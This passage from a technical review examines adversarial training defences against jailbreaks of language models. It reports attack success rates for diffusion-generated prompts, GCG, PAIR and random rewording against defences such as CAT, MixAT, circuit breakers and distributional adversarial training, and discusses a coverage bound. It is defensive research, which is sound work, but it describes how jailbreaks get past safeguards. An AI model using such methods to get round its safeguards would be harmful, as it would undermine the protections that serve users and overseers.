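Up to a weight of 5%, perturbations and paraphrases gave nearly the same trade-off between security and usefulness. Their results were also close on a second benchmark with more complex tasks, but the loss of usefulness was greater. At a weight of 1%, attack success fell from 8.6% to 6.9% with perturbations and 6.5% with paraphrases, while the share of tasks completed fell from 36.7% to about 25% with either method.

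Liu and colleagues conclude that training on perturbed features transfers to attacks in language. Their features come from a sentence encoder, whereas CAT and FreeLB perturb word embeddings. Developers train sentence encoders to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings, so a paraphrase's vector is probably fairly close to the original's, and a ball around the original's vector is a reasonable stand-in for its paraphrases. In a sequence of word embeddings, the same paraphrase replaces most of the vectors and often changes their number. This difference may explain why the detector benefited from perturbations and the language model in the SecPO trials did not.

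### Which prompts the training covers

Even a perfect search around each training prompt says nothing about prompts that are far from all of them. Hu and colleagues therefore separate two sources of error in adversarial training. One is the failure to find the worst perturbation near a training prompt. The other is that a small set of training prompts represents the full range of possible prompts badly. If the training prompts are x₁ to x_n, the model trains on points from

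B(x₁) ∪ B(x₂) ∪ … ∪ B(x_n),

where B(x) is the region that the search explores around x. A longer search enlarges these regions, but covering a very different kind of prompt usually requires a new starting point. Removing the limit on the radius, as Hu and colleagues did for CAT, doesn't change this much. In principle each region then includes every sequence of the same length, but a search of 20 steps explores only a small part of it.

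Earlier defences mostly failed against prompts Hu and colleagues generated with a diffusion language model. On Llama 3 8B, these prompts succeeded on 98% of requests with no defence, 88% with CAT, 94% with latent adversarial training and 77% with MixAT, even though MixAT trains on rephrased requests. Circuit breakers did no better than adversarial training, at 92%. Prompts built against Llama 3 8B also worked on other models far more often than GCG suffixes did. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that the prompts exploit patterns in the data all the models learned from, rather than one model's quirks.

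The paper's own method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), applies CAT to prompts from the diffusion model. Testing the two parts separately shows what each contributes. The table gives attack success rates on Llama 3 8B in percent.

| Training | Diffusion prompts | Random rewording | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbations around ordinary requests (CAT) | 88 | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Diffusion prompts without perturbations | 23 | 88 | 20 | 13 |
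| Diffusion prompts with perturbations (DAT) | 32 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The diffusion prompts cover attacks that perturbations around ordinary requests do not. Adding them to CAT reduced the success rate of such prompts from 88% to 32%. On Qwen2.5 14B, the rate was 92% with CAT and 14% with DAT.

The perturbations protect against variations on prompts that the training already covers. Adding them to the diffusion prompts reduced the success rate of random rewording from 88% to 0% and that of GCG from 20% to 8%. Random rewording scrambles letters and changes capitals, which often splits a request into different tokens, so many of the reworded prompts lie outside any ball around the original. The protection still extended to them, which is some of the best evidence against the strict form of the objection, that perturbed embeddings protect only against points inside the ball.

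The perturbations may also make the model more vulnerable to diffusion prompts, which succeeded on 32 of 100 requests with them and 23 without. But a difference of nine requests could be chance.

The choice of training prompts matters more than their number. Hu and colleagues compared training on the 16 most effective candidates for each harmful behaviour with training on the 16 least effective, keeping compliance with harmless requests at similar levels. Diffusion prompts then succeeded on 22% of requests after training on the most effective candidates and 61% after training on the least effective. Training on even one effective prompt per behaviour worked better than training on 16 ineffective ones.

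Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on the coverage error. Suppose the absolute value of the loss never exceeds M. Suppose also that, for any set of prompts, the probabilities of drawing from that set under the generator and under real language differ by at most ν on average across harmful answers. Then the average worst-case loss on generated prompts is within 2Mν of the average on real ones. With M = 5 and ν = 0.1, for example, the two averages differ by at most 1.

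The theorem fits the method only loosely. The away term in the loss has no lower bound, and Hu and colleagues removed the cut-off that Xhonneux and colleagues had used to control it. They give no estimate of ν. They also trained on the most effective prompts rather than a representative sample. Their comparison suggests this was the right choice, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

DAT trained on prompts from the same kind of generator as the attack, so the translated and past-tense requests that motivated the method would be a fairer test. None of the attacks in the main tests is designed to produce such requests, so how well DAT handles them is still unknown.
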